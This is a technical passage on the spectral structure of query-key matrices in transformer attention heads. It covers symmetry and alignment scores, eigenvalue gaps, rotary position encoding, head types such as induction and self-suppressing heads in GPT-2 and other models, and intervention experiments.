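Position encoding might explain some of the variation. GPT-2 and OPT add learned position vectors to their tokens, so heads can raise their alignment by matching positions. BLOOM lowers the scores of distant tokens by a fixed amount, while Pythia and Mistral use rotary encoding. About half of the heads in these four models are balanced. But the models also differ in training data and in many other ways, and GPT-2 small has the same positive share as Mistral. A proper test would require training models that differ only in position encoding.

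O'Desky also found that in thirteen of the fourteen models, the heads tend to resemble single-mode matrices in how their squared size divides between c, d, the antisymmetric part and the remainder. This is surprising because most heads have dozens of substantial modes. A head would show this pattern if all its modes had the same cosine t and didn't interact with each other. Its normalised alignment would then be t and its symmetry score t², just as for a single mode. Other arrangements could also produce the pattern, which O'Desky only partly explains.

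### Singular values and eigenvalues in LLaMA-3.1-8B

A large gap between a head's singular values and eigenvalues also limits how closely its query and key directions can align. The eigenvalues and singular values are the same if every query direction equals its key direction. If all the query directions are perpendicular to all the key directions, every eigenvalue is zero, however large the singular values are.

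Zhang (2026), in *SAKI-RoPE*, measured this gap while developing a method for finding the most relevant stored keys in long texts. The measure is the Henrici departure, which in its usual normalised form is

Henrici departure = √(1 − Σ_i |λ_i|² / Σ_k s_k²)

The normalized departure from normality of a query-key matrix is 0 if the eigenvalue magnitudes match the singular values, and 1 if all the eigenvalues are zero. Across the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the median was 0.982, and 80% of heads had values between 0.923 and 0.991. At the median, the sum of the squared eigenvalue magnitudes is only 3.6% of the sum of the squared singular values.

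Zhang calls this gap extreme, but random weights give an even larger one. LLaMA-3.1-8B has heads of 128 dimensions and running vectors of 4,096 entries. For independent random weights of these sizes, the expected share is about 128 / (2 × 4,096) = 1.6%, which gives a Henrici departure of 0.992. The gap is already large before training because two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space overlap little. The median trained head has somewhat more overlap than a random one.

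The same applies to complex eigenvalues. Zhang found that 87% of the eigenvalues in LLaMA-3.1-8B were complex, but a random head of the same size would have about 93%.

Even so, the gap limits both symmetry and alignment:

- The trace of W_QK² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so the median head's symmetry score is at most 0.036. Its symmetric part accounts for at most 51.8% of the squared size of the matrix. By comparison, the average for random weights is 50.01%. A head can therefore be clearly more symmetric than chance while having an almost equal antisymmetric part.
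- The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so small eigenvalues also limit normalised alignment. The limit depends on how evenly the singular values are spread. Zhang reports a median stable rank of 27.7, and a head with this value and the median Henrici departure can have a normalised alignment of at most 0.41. If its singular values were all equal, the limit would be 0.19.

These are upper limits, and the actual alignment may be much lower. A small gap doesn't imply alignment. For example, a 90-degree rotation has no gap, because both its eigenvalues have magnitude 1, but its alignment is zero.

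Three other models with standard attention showed a similar gap. Their median Henrici departures were 0.975 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.982 for Mistral 7B and 0.984 for Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, had a lower median of 0.948. Zhang attributes this to the compression, but the sizes of the matrices probably contribute. Its heads have 192 dimensions and its running vectors only 2,048 entries, which would raise the expected share for random weights to nearly 5%.

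Zhang also reports that the gap changes little with depth, unlike alignment in the vision transformers. Alignment could still show a trend with depth, because the gap only sets an upper limit on it.

### Training objectives and symmetry

Models like GPT-2 predict each token from the tokens before it, while models like BERT predict a missing token from both sides. *The underlying structures of self-attention* explains why this difference should affect symmetry. During training, the change in a layer's query-key matrix is proportional to a sum of terms of the form

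β_ij x_i x_j^T

Here x_i is the vector of the token the model is predicting, x_j is the vector of a token it uses as context, and β_ij reflects how x_j affects the prediction error.

In bidirectional training, each token in a pair serves as context for the other, so the pair contributes both β_ij x_i x_j^T and β_ji x_j x_i^T. If β_ij and β_ji are about equal, the sum of these terms is nearly symmetric. In next-token training, only the earlier token can serve as context, so the pair contributes only one of the terms. For next-token training, the paper's theory predicts that a few columns of the matrix will become much larger than the rest, which the paper calls directionality.

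This argument doesn't determine the sign of alignment. If both factors equal β, the pair changes the trace by 2β(x_i · x_j), which can be positive, negative or zero. If x_i and x_j are perpendicular, the update is symmetric but the trace doesn't change. Next-token training can also raise the trace, because a single term contributes β_ij(x_i · x_j).

Bidirectional models were consistently more symmetric, and next-token models more directional, in a comparison of pretrained models from many families, including BERT, ModernBERT, GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, as well as image and audio models.

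Pretrained models differ in many ways besides their objective, so the researchers also trained 12-layer models of both kinds on the same three text collections. The difference appeared in all three collections. In the bidirectional models, late layers became more symmetric than early ones. The next-token models developed matrices with little symmetry, and their middle layers had a strong antisymmetric part.

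This doesn't necessarily conflict with O'Desky's finding that most heads in next-token models are more symmetric than random ones, because a head can be slightly more symmetric than the random average and still much less symmetric than a typical head in BERT. The studies also analyse different matrices. O'Desky examined individual heads, while *The underlying structures of self-attention* used one matrix per layer, the sum of its heads' matrices.

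Adding heads can change the symmetry score. Suppose one head has the matrix f e^T, so faces attend to eyes, and another has e f^T, so eyes attend to faces. Each has a symmetry score of zero, but their sum is perfectly symmetric. O'Desky notes that the theory offers a partial explanation for symmetry in bidirectional models but does not explain the weaker symmetry of next-token models.

In a further experiment, the researchers started bidirectional models with symmetric query-key matrices to see whether they would learn faster:

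| model and training text | final loss, ordinary start | final loss, symmetric start | training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 layers, Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 layers, Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 layers, Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 layers, Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 layers, Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

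The time saved is the share of training epochs that the symmetric model didn't need to reach the ordinary model's final loss. The benefit was smaller in the deeper models, and one ended with a slightly higher loss. The matrices lost some symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those with an ordinary start.

Initialising W_QK as a symmetric matrix can also affect alignment. The simplest way to do this is to give queries and keys the same initial weights, which also makes the normalised alignment 1. An earlier method by Trockman and Kolter, which the paper treats as a special case, initialises W_QK close to the identity, and it improved image classification. The identity is both symmetric and fully aligned, so we can't tell from that result which property helped. A symmetric initialisation with equal positive and negative eigenvalues would be a useful control because it has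 no alignment.

### How to read a distribution of scores

A curve of layer averages can hide large differences between heads. Suppose that three of a layer's 12 heads have a normalised alignment of 0.8 and the other nine have −0.05. The average is 0.16, the same as if all 12 heads had a weak preference for similar tokens. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, some heads have a clear diagonal in their match matrix and others have none. A plot with one point per head would show such differences.

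The method of averaging also affects the result. If one head has an alignment of 0.1 and singular values that add up to 100, and another has an alignment of 0.9 and singular values that add up to 10, their plain average is 0.5. Pooling all the modes and weighting them by singular value gives 0.17, because the first head accounts for 100 of the total weight of 110.

The same problem exists within a head, where modes with positive and negative cosines can cancel. If the query direction of each mode is perpendicular to the key directions of all the others, the symmetry score reveals this cancellation:

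normalised alignment = weighted average of the cosines

symmetry score = weighted average of the squared cosines

The first average uses the singular values as weights and the second uses their squares. For a head with equal singular values, subtracting the squared alignment from the symmetry score gives the variance of the cosines. For example, if half the modes of such a head had a cosine of 0.6 and the other half −0.6, the normalised alignment would be zero but the symmetry score would be 0.36.

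Real modes can interact, so a high symmetry score doesn't prove that cosines cancel. It can also come from two features that attend to each other, as in the example with faces and eyes. The two scores together still narrow down the possibilities:

| normalised alignment | symmetry score | possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| near 1 | near 1 | favours similar tokens |
| near −1 | near 1 | avoids similar tokens |
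| near 0 | near 1 | favours similarity in some directions and avoids it in others, or links different features in both directions |
| near 0 | near 0 | links different features mainly in one direction, or combines several patterns |
| near 0 | near −1 | if a gives b a high score, b gives a a low one |

A layer average near zero could therefore come from heads in any of the last three rows, or from a mixture of heads that attend more to similar tokens and heads that attend less to them. The layer curves for vision transformers show that average alignment falls with depth, but telling these cases apart requires the scores of individual heads and the cosines of their modes.

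## How well alignment predicts what a head does

Testing whether a head's alignment predicts its behaviour requires separately measuring its attention weights, which show where the head attends.

### Measuring behaviour

A common test gives the model a sequence of n random tokens followed by an exact copy of the sequence. Random tokens have no grammar or shared topic, so heads have little to go on except token identity and position. In "cat red box cat red box", n is 3 and the second "red" is at position i = 5. Four scores record how much attention it gives to different positions:

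| score | attention weight | position in the example |
|---|---|---|
| identity | a_ii | 5, the same "red" |
| previous-token | a_i,i−1 | 4, the second "cat" |
| duplicate-token | a_i,i−n | 2, the first "red" |
| induction | a_i,i−n+1 | 3, the first "box" |

Researchers average each attention weight over positions and over many sequences. Yamagiwa and colleagues used 100 tokens repeated once in their test, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each visible position a weight below 0.01 when attending from a token in the second copy.

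The alignment score estimates how much higher a token scores with itself than with an unrelated token, and the identity score comes closest to measuring this. In GPT-2 small, head 0,3 had the highest identity score. Several other early heads also scored high, as did head 4,7, although a high score is unusual at that depth.

A head can have a high identity score without comparing words. In a model with learned position vectors, it can attend to its own position by matching those vectors. The duplicate-token score is a better test because the copy has a different position. But the copy is always n positions away, so a head that attends to a fixed distance could also score high. Varying n would identify such a head.

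The labels depend on the test. Earlier research on the task about Mary and John listed heads 0,1; 0,10; and 3,0 as duplicate-token heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced 0,10 with 0,5, which had the highest score in their test. A head can also have several labels. Head 10,7, for example, suppresses copying and also has a high induction score.

### Spectral measures and head types in GPT-2

Li compared these kinds of behaviour with the weights of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. One measure was the relative size of the antisymmetric part T, which contains the same information as the symmetry score:

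symmetry score = 1 − 2 (‖T‖ / ‖W_QK‖)²

Another was the positive share of the total eigenvalue magnitude, a close relative of normalised alignment, which the study didn't test directly. The table gives rank correlations, which compare how two measures order the heads:

| measure | previous-token score | duplicate-token score | induction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| relative size of the antisymmetric part | 0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
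| positive share | −0.63 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Heads with a larger positive share tended to attend more to duplicates and less to the previous token. Neither measure correlated with how strongly heads copy tokens to the output. This is a useful control because copying depends on the output-value matrix.

For duplicates, the symmetry score does exactly as well as the positive share, even though it can't distinguish a head that favours similar tokens from one that avoids them. The correlations therefore don't show that the sign of the eigenvalues improves the prediction.

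A correlation of 0.59 is also weak evidence about the few heads that strongly match tokens. Only two of the 144 heads have high duplicate-token scores, too few to affect a rank correlation much, so the result mostly reflects the order of heads that rarely attend to duplicates.

Li predicted that induction heads would have a large antisymmetric part, but the induction result contradicted this. Li's explanation is that these heads match tokens through information from an earlier head. To check the connection, Li measured how much each earlier head's output overlaps with the input of an induction head's W_QK. For three induction heads in GPT-2, the previous-token head 4,11 had the largest overlap of the 60 or 72 earlier heads. This confirms that the heads are connected, but it doesn't by itself explain why W_QK alone should have a large positive share.

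### The effect of position encoding

A further measure captures how much of the spectrum is complex:

complex share = Σ_i |Im λ_i| / Σ_i |λ_i|

Im λ_i is the imaginary part of an eigenvalue. The complex share is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for a 90-degree rotation, whose eigenvalues are i and −i. Li computed the complex share for seven language models and looked at where the five strongest previous-token heads ranked within each model. A percentile of 0.89 means a head had a larger complex share than 89% of the model's heads.

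| model | position encoding | median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | penalty on distance | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 0.79 |

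All three rotary models rank above all four others. If position encoding made no difference, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time (1 in 35). With only seven models, the evidence can't be stronger than that. Head size doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410M all have heads of 64 dimensions.

Random weights have a complex share of about 0.61. The strongest previous-token heads in the rotary models are near this value, while the median head in each model is at roughly 0.40 to 0.45. A head can therefore have a clear function even when its spectrum looks more random than the median head's.

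Correlations over all heads do not show this contrast. After Li accounted for the size of the antisymmetric part, the correlation between complex share and previous-token score was 0.35 in both OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410M, even though the strongest previous-token heads are near the bottom of the ranking in OPT and near the top in Pythia. The positive correlation in OPT comes from the many heads that barely attend to the previous token.

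### Structure that forms with the behaviour

Li examined 22 training checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M to find out when this structure appears. At the start, all heads were at the random baseline. In both models, the score of the eventual previous-token head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Its characteristic rotary structure emerged over the same steps, so the weights did not reliably predict in advance which head it would be. The complex share of most other heads fell later, over a training period about 100 times as long.

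Li also trained small models with penalties on parts of the query-key matrix. The models had two attention layers with four heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and 90% of the tokens fit that rule. Predicting the next token therefore required induction.

One penalty pushed W_QK towards symmetry. Another, used only in rotary models, removed the part of the score that distinguishes a token before the query from one equally far after it. Five runs of each kind gave these averages:

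| position encoding | penalty | time until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| learned vectors | none | 600 steps |
| learned vectors | on the antisymmetric part | 2.9 times as long |
| rotary | none | 940 steps |
| rotary | on the antisymmetric part | about 1.7 times as long |
| rotary | on the directional part | about 1.4 times as long |

Every restricted model eventually learned the task as well as the unrestricted ones. With learned position vectors and a symmetric W_QK, a token gives equal scores to its neighbours on either side. The causal mask hides the later neighbour, so the head can still attend to the previous token. Rotary heads could also do this another way, because position affects their scores outside W_QK.

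The penalties show that no single spectral structure is necessary for induction, at least in these small models. The spectrum can suggest what a trained head does, but quite different matrices can produce the same behaviour. A rule fitted to GPT-2 may also fail in a model with rotary encoding.

### A head that avoids its own token

Head 1,5 of GPT-2 small, the self-suppressing head whose eigenvalues O'Desky recounted, attends from a token to other members of its category. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green". But a token doesn't attend to itself or to another copy of the same word. If the text contains no other member of its category, the token attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

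A shuffled list of colours, animals, numbers and emotions makes it easy to measure how much a head attends within categories. Each token's score is its total attention to different members of its own category. Head 1,5 scores far higher than any other head in the model. Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the first attention layer with averages makes almost no difference, so the head depends on the tokens themselves, as processed by the first feed-forward layer.

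The match matrix shows the same pattern. For "red", the highest-scoring keys include "Green", "Blue" and "Yellow", but not "Red" or "RED". On average, the score is highest for token pairs with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and falls for more similar pairs. The symmetric part of W_QK alone reproduces this behaviour.

The proposed explanation uses the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors p_i of the symmetric part. A token x scores with itself

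x^T W_QK x = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)²

The squares can't be negative, so directions with negative eigenvalues always lower the self-score. But almost every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the number of negative eigenvalues doesn't distinguish this head.

A toy head shows what does matter. Let W_QK be diagonal with entries 2 and −1. The first entry of each token vector represents its category (1 for animals, −1 for colours), and the second distinguishes the members of a category:

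| key token | vector | score from "dog" = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, −1) | 3 |
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 |
| blue | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| red | (−1, 1) | −3 |

"Dog" scores highest with "cat", and each of the other three tokens also scores highest with the other member of its category, so the token-match rate is zero. But the trace is 1 and the normalised alignment is 1/3, which would suggest a moderate preference for similar tokens.

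The alignment score is right about the average. Each token scores 1 with itself and an average of 0 over all four tokens, and the trace correctly gives this difference. But the trace can't show that another member of the token's category scores higher than the token itself, even though the four vectors have zero mean and identity covariance, the ideal conditions for the trace.

The following identity holds for any two tokens x and y:

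(x − y)^T W_QK (x − y) = x^T W_QK x + y^T W_QK y − x^T W_QK y − y^T W_QK x

If each token scores higher with the other than with itself, the right side is negative, so x − y has a negative score with itself. This is possible only if the symmetric part has a negative eigenvalue. In the toy example, "dog" minus "cat" is (0, 2), which scores −4 with itself.

This kind of mutual preference therefore requires negative eigenvalues, but nearly every head has them. Head 1,5 would stand out because the differences between category members lie along directions with large negative eigenvalues. One could test this by computing the left side of the identity for many pairs and comparing the results with those of other heads.

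An existing experiment multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor α and recalculated the match matrix. Setting α to 0 or −0.5 raised the diagonal while preserving the category pattern. This shows how the scores arise, but it isn't strong evidence that the eigenvalues are special, because lowering α cannot reduce a token's self-score in any head. The experiment also didn't test how the edited head would affect GPT-2's predictions.

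### Matches between dissimilar tokens

Heads can also match tokens by a relationship that has little to do with overall similarity. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining what heads attend to in ordinary text. It reports induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match antonyms, translations, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

One of these heads helps with rhyme. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the word "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the score pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. Because the head reads the sound of "dream" from the line break after it, the query and key directions don't have to be similar even though the words rhyme.

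The usual induction score misses this head because it only counts identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. A low score on repeated random tokens is therefore poor evidence that a head does no matching.

Researchers also found a head that avoids members of the same set. They tested it on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as being in one country when one was in another. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time.

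To see how the weights produce this preference, the researchers subtracted the average from each group of vectors. In the running vectors, countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turned them into queries and keys, the similarity was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. So the head reverses a similarity already in its inputs.

Token embeddings can miss the relevant information, as another example shows. In a text about Zambia, the first part of "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A match matrix of "Ivory" and "a" would not show this interaction.

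A head can combine matching with unrelated behaviour. One early head attends from a line break to the previous line break, from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Only the first case involves identical tokens. The head has a single alignment score, which can't accurately describe all three behaviours.

### What the bare matrix leaves out

Let Δ be the distance from the query token back to the key token, and let θ_t be the angle per position by which rotary encoding turns pair t of the query and key entries. The query-key matrix at distance Δ is

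W_QK(Δ) = N + Σ_t [cos(Δθ_t) C_t + sin(Δθ_t) D_t]

N comes from any dimensions that the encoding doesn't rotate. If q_1, q_2, k_1 and k_2 are the rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to pair t, written as columns, then

C_t = q_1 k_1^T + q_2 k_2^T

D_t = q_1 k_2^T − q_2 k_1^T

At distance zero, all cosines are 1 and all sines are 0, so the ordinary W_QK contains the C_t but none of the D_t. This is why a rotary head can favour earlier tokens over later ones even if its ordinary W_QK is symmetric.

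Suppose a pair turns by 1 radian per position and contributes 10 points to a token's score with itself. If D_t contributes nothing, this pair gives an identical vector 5.4 points at a distance of one position and −9.9 points at a distance of three. If the pair turned by only 0.01 radians per position, it would still give 10.0 points at a distance of three. A head that matches repeated words across long texts should therefore rely mainly on slow pairs, but the plain trace gives these no more weight than fast ones.

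Rotary encoding can also make a head attend from a token to itself without comparing words. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They selected heads with an average attention weight of at least 0.1 at a distance between zero and four, measured on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each. Most of these heads kept more than half of that weight when they replaced the texts with random tokens.

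In each model, the queries or the keys of the selected heads were nearly the same for every token before rotation. On average, one direction accounted for over 90% of their squared size. The rotations therefore determined most of the variation in the scores. In one such head, 18,7 in Qwen2.5, each token attends to its own position. An identity test would select this head, but it does little to compare tokens.

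This adds a term to the average advantage of a token's self-score. With mean μ and covariance C, the advantage over an unrelated token at distance Δ is

trace(W_QK C) + μ^T [W_QK − W_QK(Δ)] μ

The second term is zero without rotation, but with rotation it can make a token attend more to itself than to other tokens, even if the first term is zero. When queries and keys are nearly constant, their mean is large compared with their variation, so the second term can dominate.

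Biases add more terms. If b_Q and b_K are the query and key biases, the score without rotation is

x^T W_QK y + b_Q^T W_K y + x^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms are the same for every key and drop out in the softmax, unless the model uses rotary encoding, which makes them depend on distance. Cheng and colleagues attribute the nearly constant queries and keys in Qwen2.5's first layer to large biases. Their evidence is hard to judge because elsewhere in the paper they describe the biases as much smaller than the token-dependent part.

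Normalisation changes how much a token's identity affects the attention score. Suppose the running vector doubles in length between two layers, while the part that represents the token stays the same. After normalisation, that part is half as large as in the earlier layer, in both the query and the key. Its contribution to the score of two identical tokens therefore falls to a quarter, even if W_QK is the same in both layers.

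### Evidence from interventions

To test whether a head's behaviour depends on a particular part of its matrix, which correlations can't show, Li edited GPT-2 small one head at a time, keeping only the symmetric or only the antisymmetric part of W_QK. Summed over all heads, removing the symmetric part raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 2.60, while removing the antisymmetric part raised it by 0.39.

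The symmetric part is therefore more important overall, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching. The symmetric part also links different features, such as faces and eyes. And if it is the larger part of a head's matrix, removing it changes the scores more for that reason alone.

A few heads relied heavily on the antisymmetric part. On a test of induction, removing it from head 5,1 raised the error from 0.21 to 1.77. The next-largest effect was about a fifteenth as large. The five most affected heads also included the previous-token head 4,11 and the duplicate-token head 3,0. None of the spectral measures predicted which heads relied on their antisymmetric part; the correlations were about 0.1 at most.

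In rotary models, Li removed the D_t terms from each head in turn. The table lists the head with the largest effect in each model:

| model | head | rank among previous-token heads | induction error before | induction error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 5,2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

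This is good causal evidence that these three heads use rotary position information for induction. The evidence doesn't extend to all previous-token heads, because removing D_t from most of the others had almost no effect, though other heads may have compensated.

When Tiwari and colleagues edited models that describe images to reduce hallucinations, they compared the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in two other models as well as Qwen. Lower scores are better:

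| model | no edit | W_QK edited | symmetric part edited | antisymmetric part edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 35.1 |

Editing the symmetric part clearly helped only in Qwen. Editing the antisymmetric part didn't help in any of the models, and in Qwen it lowered the score from 86.2 to 82.9 on a yes-or-no test about which objects an image contains.

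In Qwen, the edits did not raise average attention to the image in the edited layers, because increases in some heads cancelled decreases in others. Attention to the image rose by about 0.4 percentage points in each of the later, unedited layers. The edits therefore changed the model's behaviour, but not simply by increasing the edited heads' attention to the image.

The researchers selected modes by strength, not by the cosine between their query and key directions. A more direct test of alignment would change those cosines while keeping the singular values unchanged, and measure whether the head attends less to repeated or related tokens.
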